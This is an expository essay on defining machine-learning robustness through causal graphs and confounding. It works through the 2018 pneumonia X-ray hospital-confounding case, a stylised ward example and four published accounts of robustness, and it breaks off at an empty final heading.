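# Defining the robustness of machine learning systems through causal structure and confounding

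## Causal graphs, confounders and distribution shift

A machine learning system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change. Developers usually train a system on one set of examples and test it on others from the same source. Robustness concerns how well the system works elsewhere, such as in another hospital, in another year or with another scanner. One family of definitions is based on cause and effect. Under these definitions, robustness depends on what influences what in the world, which of those influences can differ between the training data and the place of use, and whether the system's predictions rely on the ones that can differ. A medical case from 2018 shows the kind of failure these definitions are meant to capture.

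Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana. In three of five such comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from institutions they had not been trained on.

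Much of the explanation lies in the different pneumonia rates at the two institutions. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image already scores 0.861 without using any information from the lungs. A separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source of an image, was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each institution. Among the features it had learned to detect was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears at the edge of the image. Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department, inpatient ward or emergency, without error. The emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and its images were archived with inverted colours and distinctive text that mentioned the portable scanner.

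Two other results are stronger evidence that the pneumonia network recognised the hospital, since the earlier result shows only that a different network could. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Neither of these was better than its score in Indiana, and the higher combined score came from separating one institution's patients from the other's. Zech and colleagues also drew artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same but varying how the cases were split between the two institutions. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at each, the network scored 0.739 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana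 figures are imprecise because the data from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise on the combined images is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

Although the networks used in 2018 are now outdated, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) finds that medical imaging models still frequently fail when they are moved between hospitals, scanners or populations.

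### What a causal graph adds

Statisticians ordinarily work with a joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of values, such as mark with pneumonia or mark without pneumonia. This is enough for prediction as long as conditions don't change. But Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that a distribution contains no information about how it would differ if outside conditions changed. We have to add that information by assuming which relationships would stay the same.

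A causal graph represents such assumptions as a diagram of variables, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The variables with arrows into B are B's causal parents. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than including one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct influence, while an arrow only allows for an influence of some unspecified size.

*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022) represents the pneumonia case as a graph in which the hospital department is a common cause of the patient's condition and the style of the image (its orientation and colouring). This makes the department a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither influences the other. It is a latent confounder because it influences the data but is not recorded in them.

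A smaller version of their graph is enough for doing sums. Let Z be the ward, with half of all patients in an emergency ward (Z = 1) and half elsewhere (Z = 0). Let Y be pneumonia, which has probability 0.8 in the emergency ward and 0.2 elsewhere. Let X be a mark that a portable scanner leaves on the image; it appears on 0.9 of the images from the emergency ward and on 0.1 of the others. The graph has an arrow from Z to Y, an arrow from Z to X, and nothing between X and Y. Given the ward, then, the mark and the disease are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are these:

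| Ward | Mark on image | Patients | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Yes | 450 | 360 |
| Emergency | No | 50 | 40 |
| Elsewhere | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | No | 450 | 90 |

The example is stylised. At Mount Sinai, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction, with 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showing pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. Z is best read as the ward together with the kind of patient treated there, since a ward does not itself give most of its patients pneumonia.

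### Seeing a mark and making one

A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable, which sets its value from its causal parents and some noise. For the ward example, take three independent random numbers U₁, U₂ and U₃, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let:

- Z = 1 if U₁ < 0.5, and otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.6 × Z, and otherwise 0
- X = 1 if U₃ < 0.1 + 0.8 × Z, and otherwise 0

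These lines reproduce the table above, but unlike a description of the data, each line also stands for a separate mechanism, so one can replace a line while leaving the rest alone. Replacing a line is an intervention. For example, fixing the mark on every image, which researchers write do(X = 1), means replacing the third line with "X = 1".

Now compare two questions. Suppose first that a radiologist picks up an image and sees the mark. How likely is pneumonia? The mark is evidence about the ward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the image comes from the emergency ward is

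P(Z = 1 given X = 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9,

and because the mark has no bearing on pneumonia once the ward is known,

P(Y = 1 given X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The table gives the same answer: 370 of the 500 patients with marked images have pneumonia. Without the mark the probability is 0.26.

Suppose instead that somebody stamps the mark on every image. The line for Y does not mention X, so nobody falls ill or recovers. The wards still hold half the patients each, and

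P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which is the rate of pneumonia that the hospital had before. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set the general formulas side by side, and the difference is only one of weights. Both average the rate of disease over the wards. Seeing the mark weights the wards by how common they are among marked images (0.9 and 0.1), while making the mark weights them by how common they are among all patients (0.5 and 0.5).

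Deriving the answer 0.5 from the model requires assuming that replacing one mechanism leaves the others intact, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy, or modularity. This assumption can fail, for example if giving patients a treatment also alters how they report the outcome, because the equation for the outcome then changes.

A classifier that uses only the mark, and predicts pneumonia whenever the mark is present, is right for 740 of the 1,000 patients. One that uses the ward is right for 800, and the mark would give it no further information about pneumonia. The mark is useful only as a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about a latent one. Its association with pneumonia is a spurious correlation, meaning one that comes neither from the input influencing the target nor from the target influencing the input. The term is slightly misleading, because the correlation is real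 and helps predict pneumonia in this hospital when the ward is unknown. It would stop being useful in a hospital that kept its portable scanners somewhere else.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) makes the same point with storks. The number of storks may help to predict the human birth rate, but breeding more storks would not raise it.

### The same table from other graphs

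Identifying the confounder requires assumptions as well as data. In the ward example, two other graphs produce exactly the same table.

In one of them, pneumonia influences the ward and the ward influences the mark (Y → Z → X). Doctors send people with pneumonia to the emergency ward, where the portable scanner is. Stamping marks on images still leaves the rate of pneumonia at 0.5, but the correlation is no longer spurious in the sense just given, because the mark is an indirect effect of the disease. In the other graph, the arrows are reversed (X → Z → Y). For example, a clerk reads the mark and sends the patient to the emergency ward, and being there raises the risk of pneumonia. Now do(X = 1) raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.74, the same as the probability given that the mark is observed. The three graphs cannot be distinguished using only records of X, Y and Z, however many there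 are. An experiment on the mark would rule out X → Z → Y but would not distinguish between the other two graphs.

Pearl concludes that confounding is a causal notion, which no definition in terms of frequencies alone can capture. This rules out the definition many researchers would like to use, that a confounder is any variable associated with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In the clerk's hospital, the ward is associated with both, but it is a step on the causal path from one to the other, not a confounder. Any definition of robustness that mentions confounders therefore requires causal assumptions, which can be wrong.

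The graph in which illness decides the ward is arguably the closest of the three to how hospitals work. But the common-cause graph is the simplest case of a latent confounder, and it holds in the ward example by stipulation.

### Predicting causes from effects

The mark is neither a cause nor an effect of pneumonia, whereas the shadows on the lung that a good radiologist looks for are an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "anti-causal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effects. They consider it ubiquitous in machine learning and give the example of reading handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand that produces the image. The classifier then has to recover the intended 7 from the image.

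The causal direction determines which probabilities should stay the same when the data change. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that a mechanism does not depend on how often its various inputs occur. Suppose the input causes the target, as when a program predicts how a cell will splice a genetic sequence. Another species has different sequences, but its splicing machinery may well be the same, in which case P(Y given X) is also the same. The trained program may still need adapting, because with finite data it will have learned a rule that fits best where the old inputs were common.

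When the target Y causes the input X, as a disease causes signs on an image, the stable part is P(X given Y). A diagnostic system needs P(Y given X), which also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain shadow appears on 80% of images with pneumonia and 10% of images without it. About 81% of patients with the shadow would have pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate of the disease, but only about 9% would at the NIH rate. A system that reported 81% at both sites would be badly wrong at the NIH, even though the disease looks the same in both places. Relying on a real effect of the disease therefore doesn't guarantee that a system's probabilities will be correct at another site.

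### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Researchers sort shifts by the part of the joint distribution that changes. One can split the joint distribution of inputs and target in two ways, as P(X) × P(Y given X) or as P(Y) × P(X given Y), and the common names refer to these pieces:

| Name | What changes | What stays the same |
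|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) |

The table follows *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), gives an older and stricter scheme that depends on causal direction. It allows covariate shift only where the inputs cause the target, and label shift (which it calls "prior probability shift") only where the target causes the inputs. For problems of this second type, which in their view usually include medical diagnosis, they define concept shift as a change in P(X given Y) while P(Y) stays the same. They wrote partly out of frustration with the terminology, having found that one paper defined "covariate shift" by a constant P(Y given X) and another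 by a changing one.

These categories do not fit the ward example well. If a hospital moves its portable scanners from the emergency ward to the other wards, the link between the mark and pneumonia changes. Anyone who sees only X and Y will then diagnose a concept shift, even though nothing about pneumonia is different. If the scanners stay but the emergency ward admits a smaller share of the patients, P(X), P(Y), P(Y given X) and P(X given Y) all change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had a category for shifts that change both factors of the joint distribution, but in 2012 they considered such shifts impossible to solve.

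The graph splits the joint distribution into P(Z) × P(Y given Z) × P(X given Z), with one factor for each mechanism. Moving the scanners changes only the last factor, and changing the mix of patients changes only the first. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this a mechanism shift, meaning a change in the distribution of one variable given its causal parents. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, describes a notation for such shifts called the selection diagram, which adds an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations. Whoever draws the diagram has to specify those mechanisms in advance.

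Defining robustness in causal terms raises two questions. The first is which causal facts the definition should rest on. It might require, for example, that a system use only the causal parents of its target, or that its predictions stay the same when someone alters only the mark. The second is what a claim of robustness is relative to. The classifier that reads the mark is right 74% of the time wherever all three mechanisms of the ward example hold. To call it robust or fragile, one must also say which of those mechanisms may change, and by how much. That information is part of a deployment setting, the stated conditions under which people will use the system. It is disputed whether a design can be robust without a stated deployment setting.

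## Definitions of robustness built on causal concepts

Four accounts published between 2018 and 2023 define robustness, or something close to it, in terms of what would happen if part of the world were different. The ward example, in which a scanner's mark predicts pneumonia only because both depend on the ward, is a good test case for all four.

### Stability under intervention

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) give the broadest account, which *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) describes as a unified conceptual analysis. They define a target as robust to a modifier if relevant interventions on the modifier, within a stated domain, change the target by no more than a stated tolerance.

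The target is whatever has to stay stable. Usually this is a trained model's performance in use, but it can also be a single prediction, or the explanation that comes with one. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the distribution of the data in the place of use. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Freiesleben and Grote would set a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Writing T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a measure of distance, the requirement is

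d(T, T under do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Because of the words "for every", a single bad case in the domain is enough to break robustness, however unlikely it is.

For the classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever it finds the mark, the target could be accuracy and the modifier could be the placement of the portable scanners. If the mark appears on a share a of the emergency ward's images and a share b of the others, the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.3 × (a − b). In the original hospital a − b is 0.8, so the accuracy is 74%. With a tolerance of six percentage points, the classifier is robust over all hospitals where a − b is at least 0.6. It isn't robust over a domain that includes hospitals where the scanners are spread evenly, which gives an accuracy of 50%, or where the two wards have swapped them, which gives 26%.

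The modifier could instead be the mix of patients. The classifier is right for 370 of the 500 patients in each ward, so its accuracy stays at 74% however many of the patients are in the emergency ward. But the mix does matter if the target is the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia, which falls from 74% to 50% when only a tenth of the patients are in the emergency ward.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) build on this account in *Lost in Vagueness* and reduce it to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". They stress that performance measures are not interchangeable. A filter that selects videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, whereas a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters.

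Stable performance alone does not make a model useful. A binary classifier that guesses at random is right about half the time in every hospital, so its accuracy is stable but poor. Freiesleben and Grote accept this. They treat robustness as relative to the model's performance under training conditions, and think it worth analysing only if that performance was reasonably good.

### Is a model more than a function?

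Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a causal concept because saying that a target is stable under changes to a modifier means saying what would happen if someone made those changes, even if no one does. If no intervention on the modifier could change the target, the modifier is not a cause of the target, and robustness holds trivially. The concept is useful when the modifier does influence the target but the target remains stable under changes within the domain.

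Freiesleben and Grote defend causal descriptions of trained models against the objection that a model is a mathematical function, and a function's input does not cause its output any more than 2 + 2 causes 4. They reply that models run on physical machines, so testing a model is an experiment on a physical system. They add that even a purely functional relation can be described causally, though they admit that such a description is more elaborate than necessary. Where there are causal dependencies beyond the function, they think only a causal analysis makes sense.

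The first answer is correct but adds little, because we can ask whether changing some pixels changes a label without knowing about the hardware. Some definitions address that question without causal vocabulary. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) call a classification robust at an input if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that input, or roughly, for all inputs close enough to it.

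However, purely geometric definitions can be too strict or too weak. One version requires a classifier that labels an image a 2 to give the same label to every image within some fixed distance. If a series of realistic images turns a 2 into a 7 in steps smaller than that distance, the classifier must label every image in the series a 2, including the 7. Hornischer proves that if such series connect all the inputs, the only robust classifications are those the classifier gives to every input or to none. Another version requires only that each image have some margin, however small, which is too easy to satisfy. Typical neural networks are continuous functions, so a network that reports a stop sign whenever its score exceeds 0.9 has some margin around every image it reports, no matter how badly it was trained. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic version, which requires the classification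 to hold for most inputs similar to the given one.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition avoids the problem raised by the series of images because it measures every change from one starting point and only within the stated domain, rather than applying the requirement again at each new image. The causal vocabulary is more useful when the modifier is something in the world. For example, moving a scanner changes which patients' images carry the mark but does not affect the patients' lungs, and studying the classifier as a function would not reveal this.

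Still, the definition is causal in a fairly limited sense. It concerns the modifier's effect on the target and requires no causal graph of wards, marks and diseases. An auditor could apply it by testing a finished model on images from several makes of X-ray machine. Causal knowledge of the data matters when someone has to choose the domain or predict the result of an untried change. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this knowledge is often incomplete, so outside textbook cases it can be hard to tell whether relying on a correlation threatens robustness or supports it.

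### Rare conditions under an unchanged distribution

Freiesleben and Grote give every case in the domain equal standing. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, build their definition on how likely the cases are. They reviewed 53 studies of how image-recognition networks cope with natural disturbances such as fog, blur and noise, found that formal definitions of robustness were largely absent, and offered a structural causal model of how an image comes about:

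| Variable | Example | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Naming the street sign | None |
| Environment: appearance | Weather, lighting | Task |
| Environment: distractors | A van in front of the sign | Task, appearance |
| Concept | The type of sign | Task, appearance |
| Sensor | Lens distortion, noise | Concept, distractors |
| Renderer | JPEG compression | Sensor |
| Image | The final picture | Renderer |
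| Label | "Stop" | Task, image |

On this account, a model is robust if it deals properly with images from common conditions and also with those for which the environment, the sensor or the renderer takes a value that is improbable under the original distribution. Ordinary test scores hide failures in these rare conditions. Suppose that snow appears in 1% of images, and that a classifier is right on 98% of the clear images and 40% of the snowy ones. Its overall accuracy is still 97.4%.

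A tester can expose the weakness with a soft intervention, which replaces a variable's mechanism with a different distribution rather than fixing the variable at one value. If the tester makes half the images snowy and still samples every type of sign, accuracy falls to 69%. The intervention changes the distribution of weather used for the test, while the true distribution stays the same.

Drenkow and colleagues distinguish robustness from distribution shift. For a street-sign classifier designed for one region, snow in that region is a matter of robustness because it is a rare draw from the original distribution. Using the classifier in another country is a distribution shift because the different landscape, languages and signs change the distribution itself.

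This distinction has some merit, because every sign in the region could have turned up in the snow. A large enough sample would eventually include snowy examples of each, whereas no amount of data from the region would include a foreign sign that doesn't exist there. But the line between the two depends on the distribution the analyst assumed. Drenkow and colleagues say that if the assumed process gives corrupted images a probability of zero, then a test set of such images is a distribution shift. Snow is rare in Florida. If the car moves to Norway, where snow is common, the distribution of the weather changes, and the same photograph of the same kind of sign now counts as part of a distribution shift. Mathematically, the tester's soft intervention and a real change of climate can be identical, since each replaces one distribution of weather with another.

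The distinction also separates cases that users would want to treat together. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues did worse in Indiana than on the combined images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. Indiana's hospitals were a different source of data, so this definition doesn't count the networks' best-known failure as a failure of robustness. It also excludes the ward example, because the mark appears on half of the images and so isn't a rare condition, and because moving the scanners changes a mechanism.

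Some later authors do not make this distinction. *From Signals to Causes* (2026), which deals with clinical risk prediction, treats changes in imaging protocols, populations and screening policies alike as interventions on the process that generates the data. Drenkow and colleagues had acknowledged rival causal views of this kind, in which robustness means predicting well on data from an intervention. Drenkow later worked with a different group on an audit method that drops the appeal to rarity. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) calls a network robust to a factor when the factor's average causal effect on performance is close to zero.

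The 2021 definition is also hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing how probable the conditions are. Most of the corruptions in the reviewed studies were synthetic, and Drenkow and colleagues found that the true likelihood of these corruptions was often unknown or unexamined. For example, adding noise to a photograph in software shows how a network handles that noise, but not whether cameras produce similar noise where the network will be used.

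### Perturbations as interventions on a manipulable cause

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, focus on which causes of the input somebody could manipulate, rather than on how rare a change is. In their graph, the input X has three kinds of cause: the target Y, a set of variables M that can be manipulated, and the remaining causes Z, which can't be. For handwritten digits, Y is the intended digit, Z includes the writer's style, and M might be a rotation or a sideways shift of the image.

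A valid perturbation is an intervention on M, which then combines with the original Y and Z to produce a new X. Interventions on Y do not count because they change the correct answer, and neither do interventions on Z, which are by definition impossible in the application. The mechanism that produces X from its causes stays the same, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a robust predictor should learn that mechanism and work out which manipulation has taken place. Such a predictor is anti-causal because it infers the label Y from its effect X, whereas in the image model of Drenkow and colleagues the label depends on the image.

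Many ordinary cases are easy to classify under this definition. Photographing an elephant in a different light is a valid perturbation because the elephant is still there, but replacing it with a rhinoceros is not. For street signs, a change of weather is valid whether snow is rare or common. A new country is a mixed case, because the scenery can change without affecting the right answer, but replacing one sign with another changes that answer.

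The training data can contain confounding between M and Y. Zhang and colleagues allow for graphs in which Y influences M, or in which another variable influences both. An intervention do(M = m) removes every arrow into M, so M and Y are no longer correlated in the manipulated data. In the ward example, M is the mark and the ward is the confounder. If technicians stamp the mark on images at random, it no longer carries any information about pneumonia, and the classifier that relies on it is right 50% of the time.

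But hospitals do not usually start stamping scans at random. When the two wards swap scanners, the mark still depends on the ward, but its correlation with pneumonia reverses. The classifier's accuracy drops to 26%, lower than under any random stamping. The definition of a valid perturbation therefore excludes the more damaging change. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for manipulations that don't depend on the class, and left to future work the case where M is an effect of Y or shares a confounder with it.

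Deliberate attacks on a classifier raise a related problem. An attacker usually searches for a small change to the pixels that produces a wrong label, so the change depends on both the image's true class and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues first describe such attacks as a specific type of intervention on M, but later say that the attacks are not guaranteed to be valid, because a manipulation that depends on Y risks changing the correct answer. Attackers can use invalid perturbations too, so a model that is robust to all valid ones could still be insecure.

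In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared a network built on the causal graph with an ordinary one. Training the ordinary network on digits shifted in one direction made it worse at recognising digits shifted in the other. The causal model did not have this problem, and it could adapt to a new shift using as little as 1% of the shifted test images, without their labels. In another experiment, on synthetic data with a known graph, they deliberately gave the model a wrong graph that treated some effects of the target as separate causes of its other effects. Accuracy fell, but the model still beat the ordinary network as long as the error was not too severe. The benefit therefore depends on having a graph that is at least roughly right, and real data do not come with a known graph.

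### Good predictions in many possible worlds

In the LessWrong post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt, 2018) came to a similar idea from a different problem, which was what it would mean for a mis-specified model to have learned the right parameters. A model is mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution.

Suppose that y is always the square of x, and someone fits a straight line. With data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1. With data between 2 and 3, the best slope is 5. The curve has no single true slope, and collecting more data from the same range doesn't help.

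Latent variables raise a further difficulty because they may have a true value that the model infers incorrectly. jsteinhardt gives the example of inferring what consumers want from the drinks they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. If some recorded variable correlates with temperature, the model may use it as evidence that a person likes cold drinks. The model can therefore infer people's preferences incorrectly even when it predicts their purchases well.

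The proposed remedy is to count a parameter value as good if it predicts well across many counterfactual distributions, meaning distributions that could have arisen but did not. The same standard applies to a latent variable. Any aspect of it that someone could measure under one of those distributions must be correct, though the rest need not match reality.

This standard can separate models that fit the observed data equally well, such as the three causal graphs that produce the same table in the ward example. How strict it is depends entirely on which worlds are on the list. Suppose the ward is a common cause. A world in which somebody stamps every image rules out only the graph with the clerk. To rule out the graph in which the disease determines the ward, the list must also include a world in which somebody reassigns patients to wards at random.

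Steinhardt regards causal reasoning as one type of counterfactual reasoning, but notes that some people treat the two as the same because they define a causal relationship as a robust statistical correlation. Ilya Shpitser, a co-author of the review by Drenkow and colleagues, objected to that definition in a comment on Steinhardt's post. He gave the example of siblings' eye colours, which have a "pretty stable" correlation because they share a common cause, even though neither sibling's eye colour causes the other's.

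The counterexample works against anyone who looks for stability only across naturally occurring populations. It is less damaging if the list of worlds includes interventions. If we give one sibling coloured contact lenses, that sibling's visible eye colour no longer predicts the other's. Steinhardt had said that, for causal questions, the list should include the relevant intervention.

For robustness, it matters that some spurious correlations are more stable than others. The correlation between siblings' eye colours is spurious, like the one between the mark and pneumonia. But a hospital can move its scanners in an afternoon, whereas the inheritance of eye colour doesn't change. A system that predicted one sibling's eye colour from the other's could work for decades, though it could fail for people who wear coloured lenses.

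Shpitser also doubted that counterfactuals avoid mis-specification, since a model of counterfactuals can itself be mis-specified. Steinhardt had conceded that it is unclear how to train a model to perform well in worlds that nobody observes.

### How the four accounts compare

| Account | What must stay stable | What may change | Where confounding enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben and Grote | Any chosen target, within a tolerance | The modifier, within a stated domain | Not in the definition; it can explain why a target moves |
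| Drenkow and colleagues | Performance on images | Environment, sensor and renderer, towards values that are rare under the original distribution | The graph allows common causes, but the definition uses only probabilities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct prediction of the target | The manipulable causes of the input | In the training data; the intervention removes it |
| jsteinhardt | Good predictions from the same parameters or latent variables | The whole distribution, across a chosen set of possible worlds | An unrecorded common cause can distort what the model infers |

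None of these accounts requires a robust system to avoid confounded correlations, and none should. The mark predicts pneumonia only through a confounder, yet no change in the mix of patients lowers the classifier's accuracy. A confounder threatens robustness when its distribution, or its influence on the input or the target, can change in a way that affects the chosen measure of performance.

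## Whether robustness belongs to a design or to a design in a stated setting

The setting, not the classifier, determines whether a confounder's influence can change, so calling a design robust seems incomplete without stating the range of conditions it covers. Some advocates of causal methods nevertheless describe systems that rely on causal mechanisms as robust in themselves.

### The case for robustness by construction

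Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe causal models as "inherently" robust as part of a wider argument about trustworthy AI. They hold that aims such as fairness, privacy and robustness conflict because each requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under a different set of changes. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute such as age changes, and robustness requires it when the environment changes. They think a causal graph can ease such conflicts by showing which paths a model should ignore and which it should keep using.

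They start from the fact that ordinary training rewards every correlation that helps predict the target, including those that hold only in the training environment. They argue that the target's causal parents remain predictive under interventions, whereas these shortcuts do not. Changing how often the parents take each value, or changing a more distant variable, does not change the equation relating the target to its parents. A model that has learned this equation should therefore give probabilities that are as correct after the change as before.

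This argument applies only to models restricted to the target's causal parents, and such a model could not detect pneumonia from the shadows it causes on the lung. The argument also needs the target's own equation to stay the same, which Binkyte and colleagues' formal definition of robustness does not guarantee. They define robustness as a bounded loss across a family of distributions, one for each environment, and they allow environments to differ in their populations, their measurements or the mechanisms that generate the data. A model can be robust over one such family but not another, so "inherently" robust must mean robust over some family that they don't specify.

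Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A wrong causal graph can make a model ignore the wrong things. Methods that learn from many environments without a graph can rely on a spurious correlation if every environment has the same confounding. Binkyte and colleagues also accept that purely statistical methods may be enough when there is only one aim and the possible changes are limited. They cite Richens and Everitt's theorem that agents robust across environments must have learned a causal model, but the theorem does not show that learning a causal model makes an agent robust.

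Binkyte and colleagues simulated 6,000 patients at three hospitals and had several models predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. A laboratory result, insurance type, age group and hospital policies all influenced readmission directly. An imaging artefact varied between hospitals but did not influence readmission. One model had access to the causal graph and used only the laboratory result and the hospital. To measure robustness, the researchers held out one hospital and scored each model's predicted probabilities there.

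The model with the graph came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but not on robustness. A model without the full graph performed best at the held-out hospital, even though it kept the artefact among its inputs. It had trained on data from six hospitals with different levels of the artefact, four of which were synthetic additions. Binkyte and colleagues attribute its advantage to this variety.

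This comparison does not cleanly test the argument about causal parents. The model with the graph left out age and insurance for fairness, although both are causal parents of readmission, and the other model was trained on data from more hospitals. The results also come from one set of invented equations, which Binkyte and colleagues call a proof of concept. Still, the equations show why the graph was of limited help. Hospital policy added 0.2 to the readmission score at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second, but subtracted 0.3 at the third, where extending the trend would have predicted an increase of 1.4. The graph has an arrow from hospital to readmission, but it does not give the size of the effect at a hospital that supplied no data.

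The explainability score measured how much of the variation in a model's predictions came from features that the researchers had designated as legitimate. As Binkyte and colleagues point out, the model with the graph was guaranteed a perfect score because it used only those features. They had to measure its robustness, which had no such guarantee.

### The argument that no design works everywhere

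Any pneumonia classifier, however it was built, would have zero accuracy in a hospital where every patient it flags is healthy and every other patient has pneumonia. Such a hospital is absurd but logically possible.

The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning generalise the point. Suppose the training data leave out four patients, each of whom is either sick or healthy, so that there are 16 possible patterns. Any classifier will be right about two of the four on average over those patterns. One learning method can beat another only if some patterns are more likely than others, and the data from other patients can't establish that without further assumptions. A claim of robustness to every possible change is therefore false for any classifier that does better than chance. This is one reason to define robustness as stability within a stated domain and tolerance, and to ask, as Tamponi and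 colleagues do, what a system is robust to.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a universal guarantee of robustness, but not a very broad one. A defender of causal designs can fairly argue that nobody needs a classifier to work in unrealistic hospitals. Pneumonia inflames the lungs in Indiana just as it does in New York, and a system that relied on this fact alone might work in every hospital that anyone will ever build. However, "every hospital where the disease works as it does here" is already a stated range of changes. The remaining dispute is about how wide a range a causal design can cover and whether its developers need to state it.

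### Two hospitals and a third

We can test this with the ward example. One classifier predicts pneumonia whenever the scanner's mark is present. Another is given the patient's ward and predicts pneumonia for everyone in the emergency ward. In hospital A, the portable scanners are mainly in the ordinary wards. In hospital B, the scanners are in their original places, but only a tenth of the patients are in the emergency ward. Pneumonia is as common within each ward as before.

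| | Original hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in the emergency ward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mark rate in the emergency ward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mark rate elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of the classifier that reads the mark | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Probability of pneumonia given the mark | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Share of pneumonia cases that this classifier flags | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
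| Accuracy of the classifier that sees the ward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier that reads the mark fails clearly in hospital A, but in hospital B its accuracy is still 74% in each ward.

When the classifier is moved to hospital B, it is robust in its accuracy but not in its calibration. A system is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it assigns a given probability of disease, that proportion have the disease. A version of this classifier that reported the original hospital's probabilities would assign a 74% probability of pneumonia to every marked image. The correct figure in hospital B is 50%, because out of 1,000 patients there, 180 have marked images and 90 of those have pneumonia.

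The stable accuracy of 0.74 is also no better than that of a classifier that never reports pneumonia, because 740 of the 1,000 patients in hospital B are healthy. An auditor who checked only accuracy would not notice that the classifier that reads the mark now misses about two-thirds of the pneumonia cases, compared with about a quarter originally.

The classifier that sees the ward is the best case for robustness by construction. The ward is the causal parent of pneumonia in this graph. The classifier is right for 80% of the patients in each ward, so neither the scanners nor the mix of patients affects its accuracy, and the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 remain correct too. Its developers could know all this without visiting either hospital. (Comparisons across real populations include evidence against choosing features this way, but here the graph is correct by stipulation.)

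Another hospital, C, sends people with suspected pneumonia straight to a respiratory ward. Its rate of pneumonia is 0.2 in the emergency ward and 0.8 elsewhere, and everything else matches the original hospital. The classifier that uses the ward is right for only 20% of patients at hospital C, while the one that uses the mark is right for 26%. The causal design does worse than the spurious one because hospital C changes the one mechanism the causal design depends on, the rate of pneumonia given the ward.

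"Robust by construction" is therefore acceptable as shorthand for "robust to any change that leaves the target's own mechanism alone". This is still a claim about a design in a setting, but the setting is wide and the graph identifies it in advance, which is an advantage for buyers. A buyer of the classifier that reads the mark has to ask about the scanners and, for calibration, the mix of patients, while a buyer of the other classifier has to ask only whether pneumonia is as common in each ward as it was in the training data.

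### What the standards attach robustness to

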